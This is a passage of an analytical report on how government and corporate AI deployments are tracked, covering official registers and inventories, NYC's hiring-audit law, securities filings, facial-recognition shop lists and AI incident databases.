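The estimate for Norway is 179 × 65 / 48, or about 242 systems, so the national register would have 74 per cent of them. The Dutch register is much larger but would have only 5 per cent, because the estimate for the Netherlands is 1,507 × 168 / 9, or about 28,000. France would have about 565 systems and the UK about 3,000. The US estimate, about 36,000, depends on a single match. Das and Guha published the counts but did not make these calculations. Neither international collection is a watchdog's list, so the estimates don't measure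 what share of the relevant systems the Public Law Project (PLP) or the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has found.

The Dutch estimate is not credible, and the reasons would apply to most lists of government AI. One reason is that the formula assumes researchers have found every match. Das and Guha say they may have missed some because of differences in language, naming, timing or level of detail. According to Peljto and colleagues, the German researcher Lorenz found the same applications on several German platforms under different names or with conflicting descriptions. Because m is in the denominator, every missed match makes N larger, especially when m is small. Nine more matches would halve the Dutch estimate, to about 14,000, but would only reduce the Norwegian one from 242 to 204.

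Missed matches can't be the whole explanation, though. The Dutch total would fall to 2,000 only if the lists shared about 127 systems, and a manual check is unlikely to have missed 118 of them. More likely, the two lists cover different populations. About 41 per cent of PSTW's records across all countries are pilots, while Dutch public bodies may register a system before deployment but don't have to. A Dutch pilot could easily be in PSTW but have little chance of being in the register. The nine matches are also unusual in that six describe systems that are past development but apparently no longer running, compared with 3.8 per cent of the register's other entries.

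The formula also assumes that every system is equally likely to be on a list. This is false even in Norway, where the lists agree best. Das and Guha's percentages imply that the register has counterparts for 33 of PSTW's 39 Norwegian pilots (85 per cent) but only 15 of its 26 other Norwegian records (58 per cent). If some systems are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, the lists will overlap more than the formula assumes, and the estimate will be too low.

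Copying has the same effect. If one list's compilers took entries from the other, those entries would match without having been found independently. The errors can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, and they may not cancel out. The Norwegian figure may be a fair guess at the number of projects that public bodies are willing to publicise, but it can't include systems that had no chance of appearing on either list, which are the ones watchdogs most want to find.

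### Watchdog lists against official registers

The most useful test would be to compare a watchdog's list with the official register for the same government. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for PLP's register and the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), or for the two Canadian registers.

The totals give only a wide range for the number of distinct systems on the official and unofficial lists combined. Based on figures from CTV News, about 288 of the tools on the Canadian watchdog register were federal. The official register has 409 systems, so the two lists together cover between 409 and about 697, depending on how many of the 288 are also on the official register. In the UK, PLP's 55 tools and the 133 official records in Das and Guha's data together cover between 133 and 188.

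According to the Government of Canada, officials assembled the first version of its register from existing sources, including access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Joanna Redden's team had built its watchdog register from some of the same kinds of material. A system that someone had already asked about could therefore appear in both, so a high overlap between the two registers would reveal little about the systems nobody had asked about.

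The UK's official standard applies to central government departments and certain other public bodies, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). PLP's register also includes tools used by police forces and several local authorities. A police tool that appears only on PLP's register may be outside the official scheme, so its absence from the official hub does not show that anybody broke a rule.

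A fair test would be to search the hub for each central government tool on PLP's list, leaving out any that have closed. With 55 tools to start from, this would probably take a researcher a week or two. The result would be the first direct evidence of how much PLP adds to what the government already publishes.

Public bodies had registered fewer than ten tools by 2022. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* suggests that this may have been partly because fewer systems were in use then. That is probably a small part of the reason at most, because when PLP launched its register soon afterwards, it had already documented, working from outside government, far more tools than the official records described.

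### Missing systems

The best way to check an agency's public list is to compare it with the internal one, which outsiders rarely see. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose agencies include border control and immigration enforcement, left 66 AI uses on its internal inventory out of public reporting without formal justification. Its inspector general found the omissions in an audit, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. Watchdogs could not have arrived at that count by searching public documents. Some of the exclusions may have been legitimate, because federal law requires publication only "when practicable".

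Officials themselves sometimes disclose gaps in an inventory. The FBI had 19 entries in the US Justice Department's 2024 inventory and 50 in its 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop (2026), a news site that covers federal technology. In August 2026 the bureau's top AI official said it had approved 139 uses, as reported in FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI may have approved some of the additional 89 after it compiled the inventory, and approval doesn't prove that anyone has started using a tool, so it's unclear from these figures how many uses the inventory omitted.

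Whole organisations can also be absent. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada's official register has entries from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Many of the others are probably small, and some may use no AI. Readers can't distinguish those from agencies that use AI but didn't appear in the existing records, because the register has no entries from agencies declaring that they have no uses. The American inventories are better in this respect, at least in principle, because agencies can report that they have no uses. In 2023, three of the 23 agencies that auditors examined did so.

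Participation in Germany's main federal platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, is voluntary. It opened in January 2025 with 46 working applications, and by May 2026 it described 115 active systems and 205 that were in planning, being wound down or somewhere in between. (Peljto and colleagues say in a footnote that two-thirds of the entries are operational, but their own counts give 36 per cent, so they probably meant that two-thirds are not.) The increase may reflect wider use of AI or agencies' greater willingness to list their systems. The same uncertainty affects the Dutch register, because so many municipalities had registered nothing.

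Rules can make an omission permanent, as with the policing and migration systems that the EU's AI Act keeps out of public view. The European database was still unavailable when Peljto and colleagues did their audit in 2026. Once it opens, its public part will leave these systems out, and comparing it with other public registers won't show how many there are.

The definition of AI will exclude other systems. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 cite linear and logistic regression, two common statistical methods, as examples of techniques that are not AI. Critics worry that simple scoring and eligibility rules could also be left out of the database, although they can do just as much harm to the person being scored. The British scheme is broader, and about a tenth of the tools in it are rule-based classification systems.

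### Wrong and empty entries

Even when an inventory lists a system, the entry can be wrong. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a check of the inventories for fiscal year 2022. Twenty civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were in production. Five agencies had given comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as entries that omitted the stage of development. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

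Another GAO review, of cybersecurity at DHS, found that one of the two AI uses the department had listed in that field was not AI. DHS had no process for verifying that entries were AI, so there's no reason to think such mistakes were confined to cybersecurity.

American inventories have improved since then, though mainly in completeness. GAO told 15 agencies to correct their lists. When DHS submitted its 2023 inventory in response, GAO still found gaps. In February 2026, GAO found that the department's latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes, but it did not establish whether the systems worked or how they affected people. Agencies still report on themselves, and some offices remain unsure what to report or in how much detail, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

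An entry can meet every requirement and still give readers very little information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, uses an app called Mobile Fortify that sends pictures of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by the border agency. ICE states in its entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry includes no monitoring results or performance rate. A watchdog could cite it to show that the app exists and that ICE considers it high-impact, but not to show that the app is accurate.

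The inventories' classifications need the same caution. ELITE extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants so that officers can find people. DHS presumed that the tool was high-impact, then decided that it did not meet the threshold. High-impact systems need testing before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight, and the department that has to provide those safeguards also decides whether they apply.

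Das and colleagues found that 24.4 per cent of entries in Canada's official register did not specify what data the system used, and that many others gave only phrases such as "internal documents". They also found that some entries openly described a pilot or an experiment, while others promised accuracy or efficiency and mentioned no limits, even for tasks in which mistakes are likely. The entry for one tool, which checks identity documents by computer vision, covers poor images and new kinds of fraud only with the phrase "when certain criteria are met". These omissions could easily lead a reader to think that the tool never fails, though they aren't false statements.

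Officials had left the German platform's fields for data protection assessments empty for every system that Peljto and colleagues analysed, without saying why. Here too, outsiders can't tell whether anyone carried out the assessments. Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana, who surveyed 34 registers in the EU, recommended that public bodies be required to justify blank fields, which would at least settle this question.

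Even a detailed register entry can miss important hazards. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The entry lists the data, the legal articles, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure, and notes that the city has done data protection and fundamental rights assessments. The researchers then worked with eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices to map how the tool fits into the welfare system. The group identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including deteriorating performance and people being unable to contest wrongful decisions. One tool and eight participants are too few to support broad conclusions, but Avola is a favourable case for registers, since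 many entries contain far less information.

Writing the entries seems to have some value inside government. Nieuwenhuizen found that registration made Dutch civil servants think about whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. An outside list can't easily replicate this benefit, because the person writing it isn't responsible for the system.

### Out-of-date records

An accurate entry can become wrong if nobody updates it. Public Law Project's (PLP's) web page for its register still shows the October 2023 count and the launch statement, which contrasts PLP's list with the much shorter official one. The official hub had 133 records by mid-2026, so a journalist who relied on the page today would wrongly conclude that PLP's list is still the longer of the two.

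Old entries can still be useful. A lawyer who wants to know how a tool worked when it rejected a client's claim in 2023 may be better off with a 2023 description than a new one. But readers go wrong when they take an old entry as evidence of current use, or an unchanged total as evidence that the government has stopped adding tools.

Official registers go out of date too. Federal agencies must publish an inventory at least once a year, so a tool adopted just after publication can go unlisted for most of a year. ICE began using Mobile Fortify in May 2025, and DHS published its 2025 inventory in January 2026. FedScoop reported that the department later updated the list, months past the deadline, and retracted some of the deployment statuses. Anyone who had copied the January version into a separate database would have had to find and correct those entries.

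Missing identifiers make the inventories hard to correct. Some American agencies don't give their AI uses permanent identifiers, and the consolidated federal lists for 2023 and 2024 left out identifiers altogether, according to Brookings. When a name disappears from the list and a similar one appears the next year, outsiders can't be sure whether the agency replaced the system or renamed it.

The totals are also hard to compare over time. Brookings calculates that the 2025 total of more than 3,600 uses was five times the 2023 figure, which implies about 720 uses in 2023. GAO had counted about 1,200 for fiscal year 2022. Federal agencies are unlikely to have abandoned 40 per cent of their AI uses while ChatGPT was rapidly gaining users, so the drop probably reflects changes in what they counted. Some of the later growth may have the same cause.

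Canada has published only a first version of its register. The government planned to consult the public in 2026 and then have institutions regularly update an improved version. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, a response to the proposal, Scassa suggested showing how the number of entries changes over time, with the full data still available to download. Lorenz's plan for a German register goes further by keeping a dated copy of every change. Das and Guha include the date of the last update among the few items that every register should have. A watchdog could add that date with almost no effort. PLP may not have the staff to recheck 55 tools every few months, but if it put a date beside each one, a lawyer or journalist could see how much checking they still had to do.

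## How corporate AI deployments are tracked without freedom of information law

Freedom of information law applies to public bodies, so a private company can usually keep its contracts, test results and internal assessments to itself, and it can call them trade secrets if anyone asks for them. The Public Law Project spent more than three years trying to obtain the criteria behind the Home Office's marriage tool, but it could appeal whenever officials refused. Nobody can bring a similar appeal over the software a supermarket uses to spot shoplifters or an employer uses to rank applicants.

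British law lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them, through a subject access request. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, has helped shoppers make these requests after face recognition systems misidentified them (*Shops’ use of live facial recognition*, 2024). But each request covers only the person who makes it, and that person must first suspect that a system exists. Some shoppers also had to give the software company they were complaining about more personal data, as proof of identity.

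Outside suppliers make corporate AI even harder to track. Job applicants deal with the employer and may never learn who made the software that scored them. The employer may know little about it too. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that most employers that use automated hiring tools lease them, and that typically neither the employers nor their auditors can see the supplier's training data or how the model works.

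### Signs in shops

Some laws force companies to disclose what they are doing. Face scanning by the American supermarket chain Wegmans attracted attention after the company put up signs in its Manhattan and Brooklyn stores, as New York City requires, according to WSKG's *Why it matters that Wegmans and other retailers are gathering biometric data* (2026). Rochester, in the same state, has no such law, so a shop there could install the same cameras without a sign.

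The sign mattered mainly because it led journalists to ask questions. According to the ACLU of Maine, Wegmans then said it looks for people involved in earlier incidents on its property and, case by case, people the police have brought to its attention. The company also said it uses only face recognition, without voiceprints or retinal scans, and only in a few stores with "elevated risk". Privacy advocates complained that the sign suggested much more extensive surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *US grocery store chain faces backlash over its use of facial recognition*. Companies have good reason to word legal notices broadly, to cover things they might do later. A tracker can therefore cite a sign as evidence that a shop collects biometric data, but it is weaker evidence of which kinds.

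### New York City's hiring law

New York City also has a disclosure law for hiring software, Local Law 144, which it began enforcing on 5 July 2023. Employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The law was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and in principle it gives a watchdog almost everything needed to compile an inventory of these tools.

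Wright and colleagues tested how much information it provides in practice. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of employers that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, plus some leading internship providers. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

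The study found audits from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The figures come from the law's first five months, and the sample leans towards professional jobs.

The study does not establish that 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered, and two employers could use identical software with only one of them covered. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The second column below applies the city's rules to each.

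| Why a search might find nothing | Would the employer be in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding it to reduce legal risk | Yes |
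| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | Not for the notice, but it must still publish the audit |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Asking the employers didn't help much. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Requiring employers to declare whether they use these tools would remove some of the uncertainty. Some companies already state on their websites that they don't, though students sometimes mistook those statements for the required notices.

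The published audits may also be more favourable than audits overall. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 often prompts questions in American discrimination cases, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

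One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Researchers know what it contained because Gerchick and Watson had saved a copy in an archive of published audits. The city keeps no central collection, so saving copies is one of the most useful things a watchdog can do here.

Enforcement was weak for at least the law's first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. DCWP had also reviewed published bias audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. If both reviews began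 with published audits, as DLA Piper describes, neither could have identified employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It now has more money and staff, and a commissioner with subpoena authority who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The commissioner, Sam Levine, has promised to emphasise enforcing existing laws, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. It is unclear whether any employer has paid a penalty under Local Law 144. DLA Piper's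 summary of the Comptroller's audit doesn't mention one.

Other places are also adopting notice rules. Illinois employers have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). A notice sent only to applicants will help a tracker only if an applicant shares it. Job advertisements can also provide clues, such as a request for experience with a particular hiring product, but the employer may only be planning to buy it.

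### Securities filings and lawsuits

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, must disclose in their filings any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be liable for misleading statements, so these filings deserve more trust than most of what companies publish about AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) tests whether the filings cover the harm that AI systems cause.

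The researchers took 9,001 incidents from three public databases and identified the organisations that had provided or deployed each system. They collected 18,229 filings from the 328 organisations registered with the SEC. Two AI models then sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as privacy violations and security flaws. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

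In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, a type of risk Alphabet disclosed in neither filing.

In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company disclosed the relevant risk neither before nor after the event. It disclosed the risk both before and after in 845 incidents (44.5 per cent), only afterwards in 99 and only beforehand in seven. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, which include errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

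Some companies disclose so many types of risk that a few would match their incidents by luck. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 29 per cent of the harms to society, but the real figure was 1 per cent. Their explanation is that such harms seldom cost the company anything, because no individual has a clear claim against it.

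Disclosure is improving overall. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But these disclosures are of limited use for an inventory, because a company can disclose a type of risk without naming any system. Almost half of the valid matches between incidents and disclosures rested on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7 per cent).

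The filings are also weakest on the companies that an inventory of deployments most needs to cover. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58 per cent of incidents involving AI that they provided to others, but in only 24 per cent of those where they used another provider's system. Private companies appear only if they are registered with the SEC. The study links OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but excludes it, Anthropic and others because they are not registered. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no registered company, though some of those presumably concern governments and foreign firms.

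Lawsuits cover fewer deployments but in more detail. Illinois penalises companies that break its restrictions on the use of biometric data, which has led to cases against retailers including Target, Walmart and Home Depot, according to WSKG. A complaint identifies the company and usually describes the system, but it is only an allegation, and a settlement may leave the facts unresolved. Lawsuits can also make an inventory out of date. For example, Facebook stopped using face recognition in late 2021, within a year of a $650 million settlement over Illinois privacy law (Allmendinger et al.).

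### Products without employers

Most workplace monitoring happens out of public view, so Coworker.org, an American labour organisation, catalogued the products sold to employers. Its *Bossware and Employment Tech Database* (2021) lists more than 550 products for managing workers, from hiring software to productivity monitors, with their makers and investors. "Bossware" is software that employers use to watch their staff. The database doesn't show which employers use each product.

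In its *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information*, Coworker.org describes its method as participatory field and market research. The accompanying report, *Little Tech Is Coming for Workers* (2021), credits one person with researching and creating the database, which contains a lot of products for one person to recheck. Coworker.org published a new report on suppliers around the world, *Little Tech Goes Global* (2025), but readers can't learn from a report which of the original entries are still correct.

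Workers could supply the missing information about which employers use which products. Coworker.org has an online form, *Your Experience with Bossware and Employment Tech*, where they can anonymously describe the technology they have encountered. Anonymity protects people who might otherwise lose their jobs, but it makes their reports hard to check. A second worker's account from the same firm, or a screenshot of the login page, would help confirm a report.

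Suppliers sometimes disclose who uses their software, because they like to advertise their customers. Monitoring platforms publicly name clients including Dunkin' Donuts, Anytime Fitness, Ace Hardware and Comfort Inn, according to divfn's *Worker’s Data Should Not be a Business Asset*. Several of these are franchise brands, so a logo on a supplier's website may mean only that one franchise owner bought the software. The logo may also stay on the website after the contract ends.

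Researchers can find out what a product does by using it. A team that included researchers from Northeastern University signed up to nine worker-monitoring platforms as an employer, set up the service for workers, logged in as an employee and captured the data each platform sent elsewhere. All nine sent workers' identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to third parties. The team recorded 121 instances of this, and the recipients included Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Three of the nine platforms had features that could track a worker's precise location at any time.

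This is some of the best evidence available about corporate systems, because the researchers observed the transfers directly rather than relying on the suppliers' privacy policies. The method only works on products that an outsider can sign up for, so it can't cover systems that employers built for their own use. It also doesn't reveal who has bought a product.

### Two lists of shops that scan faces

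Face recognition in shops is easier to track by company, and campaigners in both Britain and the United States have tried. Big Brother Watch's *Stop Facial Recognition* lists 43 British companies and venues that use live face recognition, which compares people's faces with a watchlist as they walk in. It names the supplier for 35 of them, and 32 of those use Facewatch.

Some entries have strong evidence. Dozens of people have contacted Big Brother Watch after shops wrongly stopped them. In one case, staff at a Home Bargains store searched a teenager's bag and told her to leave, and Facewatch later admitted the mistake in correspondence. In 2022, Big Brother Watch complained to the data protection regulator about Southern Co-op's use of Facewatch, and in March 2023 the regulator concluded that Facewatch had breached data protection law. Other retailers, such as Iceland and Sainsbury's, announced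 their own plans.

But readers can't tell which entries have this kind of support, because the table has no column for sources, dates or number of shops. A London wine bar gets one line, as does Asda, which was running a trial in five supermarkets. Many independent shopkeepers use the SPAR, Londis and Nisa brands, so each of those entries might refer to one shop or hundreds.

The page also seems out of date or inconsistent in places. In November 2026 it still gave 35 as the number of Southern Co-op stores with the technology, the same figure as in Reuters' *'Orwellian' facial recognition cameras in UK stores challenged by rights group* (2022). One part describes a rollout to 200 Sainsbury's stores, while another mentions only a trial in two and a reported expansion to five more. House of Fraser appears in the text as a user but not in the table. Big Brother Watch invites tips, so readers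 could easily send these corrections.

The American list, by the campaign group Fight for the Future, records uncertainty better because it sorted retailers into those that use face recognition, those that might and those that won't. An early version covered 29 chains, according to RetailWire's *Can facial recognition outlast its bad press?*. The campaign relied on arrests and lawsuits to identify the six current users. It put 15 chains in the middle group because they had not replied or had implied in public documents that they might use the technology. The other eight had promised not to use it.

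Companies could get their entries changed, sometimes quickly. Fight for the Future's *New Report and Scorecard Shows Which Retailers Are Using Facial Recognition* (2021) listed Walmart and Kroger as users in May. By mid-July, after the public sent thousands of tweets and emails, both had promised not to use the technology, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Civil rights groups want retailers to halt facial recognition* (2021). But a denial wasn't always enough, and Apple stayed on the list of users after telling a journalist that it didn't use facial recognition in its stores (The Next Web, 2021). Fight for the Future's *24 major U.S. retailers added to the list that’s tracking stores* (2021) reported that Macy's had contacted the campaign to confirm that it used the technology. By then, the list had grown to 53 retailers.

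Walmart, Kroger and Home Depot were all in the "will not use" group in 2021, but all three now use face recognition, according to their privacy policies as KRDO describes them. The campaign seems to have noticed at least one of these changes, since an undated blog post, *Ban Facial Recognition in Stores*, gives Home Depot as an example of a current user on its list. A privacy policy can overstate what a company does, just as a sign can, but it is probably better evidence than a five-year-old promise to campaigners. A scorecard that includes promises needs to show when the company made them and when somebody last checked them.

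### Uses that leave no public trace

AI is easier to track in shops than in hiring. Shop cameras are in places anyone can enter, one supplier dominates the British list, and shoppers whom staff wrongly throw out know that something has happened. Rejected job applicants get the same email whether a person or a program made the decision, and they can't see how other applicants fared. Watchdogs therefore have no lead to follow unless someone complains or publishes an audit.

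Corporate AI uses are hardest to track when none of the substitutes for freedom of information law works. For example, a privately owned company might build its own software to rank applicants or set workers' shifts, and decide that no disclosure law applies. It has no supplier that might advertise the sale, it makes no SEC filings, and researchers can't sign up to test the software. Only an employee, a lawsuit or a regulator with the power to demand documents is likely to reveal it. The same is true when a firm's staff use a general-purpose chatbot to screen CVs, and even their managers may not know.

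## How incident databases turn news reports into records

The public sometimes learns about a company's internal software only because it goes wrong and a journalist hears about it. Incident databases start from the resulting news stories. They don't need the company's cooperation, so they can cover systems that aren't in any inventory, but they depend on what reporters noticed and were able to publish.

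The AI Incident Database has detailed public rules for turning a story into a record, which its editor, Daniel Atherton, and its founder, Sean McGregor, revised on 1 October 2026. The main principle in their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) is that the database records publicly documented allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Editors check that a source supports what they write and consider how independent it is, but they usually can't inspect the software or see the company's logs. A record therefore means that somebody publicly made a reasonably credible claim, which may turn out to be wrong.

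### From a story to an incident number

Editors record reports and incidents separately. A report is a source document, usually a news article. An incident is the editors' own short, numbered account of an event, and it can have many reports attached. Ten articles about one crash make ten reports and one incident, and a lawsuit over the crash two years later adds an eleventh report. If the database counted articles instead of incidents, its totals would largely measure press interest.

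Before creating an incident, editors have to answer four questions. The examples come from the guide.

| Question | Enough for a new incident | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Did a specific event happen? | A collision involving a self-driving car | A paper showing that a type of model is open to attack |
| Did the harm depend on the AI? | An attacker tricks a support chatbot into handing over an account | Ordinary access settings expose staff data that a company collected for an AI programme |
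| Was there harm or near harm? | A bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who cloned a voice | A chatbot goes offline and thousands of users complain |
| Is the event new to the database? | A robotaxi blocks an ambulance | A regulator later opens an inquiry into the same obstruction |

The second question is a but-for test. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The AI doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one, and it doesn't have to malfunction. If a fraudster uses a deepfake tool to steal someone's money, the incident passes the test even if the tool worked as its makers intended.

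An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors can record a robot's dangerous movement if a worker cuts the power, but they usually don't if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This keeps the database from filling up with routine safety stops, but it means the records can't show how often built-in safeguards work.

Editors can record reports of a danger that has not yet led to an event as an "issue". For other reports, they search for an existing record under the names of the people, places, companies and systems involved, including alternative spellings. This gets harder as the database grows, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would match new reports to old incidents. Editors can record a separate event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and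 similar harm.

Editors then write a title and a description of about 500 characters. They qualify claims from a pending lawsuit with "allegedly" or "reportedly", and keep the qualifier if the company settles without admitting anything. Once a court or regulator has formally found a violation, editors can state it as fact. The database originally had no titles. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), McGregor's founding paper, explains that this was because descriptions change as people learn more, and because companies and non-profits would struggle to agree on a title.

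Finally, editors tag the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. They add a general class to each name, such as "law firms" for a particular firm, so that readers can find similar cases. They must not guess, so if a lawyer files a brief with invented citations and doesn't disclose which chatbot wrote it, editors can't tag OpenAI as the developer just because ChatGPT is popular.

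### A false alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after gun-detection software reportedly mistook an empty Doritos bag for a firearm. Editors at the AI Incident Database recorded the case as *Incident 1250* before the current guide came out, but the record illustrates every step.

The event has a date and a place, and the student was harmed, but the AI's role is harder to judge. ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025) reported that school safety officials had quickly determined there was no weapon, yet the student was still handcuffed. At least one official blamed human error instead of the software, according to a headline collected in OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025).

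The incident still passes the but-for test, because the police would almost certainly not have searched someone for eating crisps without the software's alert. Passing the test doesn't settle whether the software deserves more blame than the people who failed to call off the response, and the guide warns editors not to treat it as if it did.

The record has three reports attached, from CBS News, ABC7 and the Guardian. The Guardian's headline, *US student handcuffed after AI system apparently mistook bag of chips* (2025), qualifies the claim with "apparently". In November 2025, software from the same company, Omnilert, reportedly raised a false alarm at nearby Parkville High School, and staff moved students as a result. Editors gave that event its own number, 1267, and linked it to the earlier incident. Since the system and the mistake were similar, they could perhaps have made it a variant,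 and a count of incidents would then show one false alarm instead of two.

The title begins "Alleged False Positive by Omnilert AI Gun Detection System", and most of the description is just as careful. But one sentence states without any hedge that the system issued a false alert and that Omnilert operated it, whereas the tags list Omnilert as the developer and the county's public schools as the deployer. Who operated the system matters to anyone who wants to know who was responsible. The description also leaves out the safety officials' finding, so a reader has to open the ABC7 report to learn that people had a chance to stop the search.

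A machine-generated label on the same page gives "AI" as the main cause. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification*, such labels come from two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The first summarises and classifies the incident, and the second rates the severity of the harm. The page marks the label as machine-generated, but a researcher who downloads and counts thousands of labels will not see that officials disputed this one.

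### The OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository

The OECD's monitor automates nearly all of this work. Event Registry, a commercial service, groups news articles into events. Since November 2024, the monitor has retrieved events with AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car", and used language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and everything else, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. At launch, the monitor scanned 150,000 news sources, the OECD reported, far more than volunteers could read.

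Its page on Kenwood has dozens of articles, including several in Spanish and Italian, compared with three in the AI Incident Database. Under each article is a model-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The explanation under the headline that blamed human error still attributes "a pivotal role" to the software's malfunction. Much the same paragraph appears under article after article, and this repetition isn't independent confirmation, though an editor might well agree with the conclusion.

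The monitor includes hazards in which nothing has gone wrong. It also includes composite stories, which are poor units for counting because they describe a trend or many separate cases. In July 2026, for example, the OECD site listed a round-up of AI-assisted fraud in the United States, Britain and Africa as a single incident, with losses of $893 million in the US alone.

One event can also produce duplicate entries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window. Articles about the same event that appear further apart may therefore become separate entries. Coverage of a death, for example, often continues for months as families sue and journalists write longer pieces.

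To measure the effect, the researchers looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of raw entries had risen almost tenfold, but the cleaned counts were too small to support any trend.

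In the AI Incident Database, the same question produced two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, twice as many as in the cleaned OECD data, although the OECD monitor is several times larger. The searches were not identical, so this comparison may not hold for other topics. Three of the other matches were safety tests of chatbots. The human-edited database also contained three composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, mainly because of two composites.

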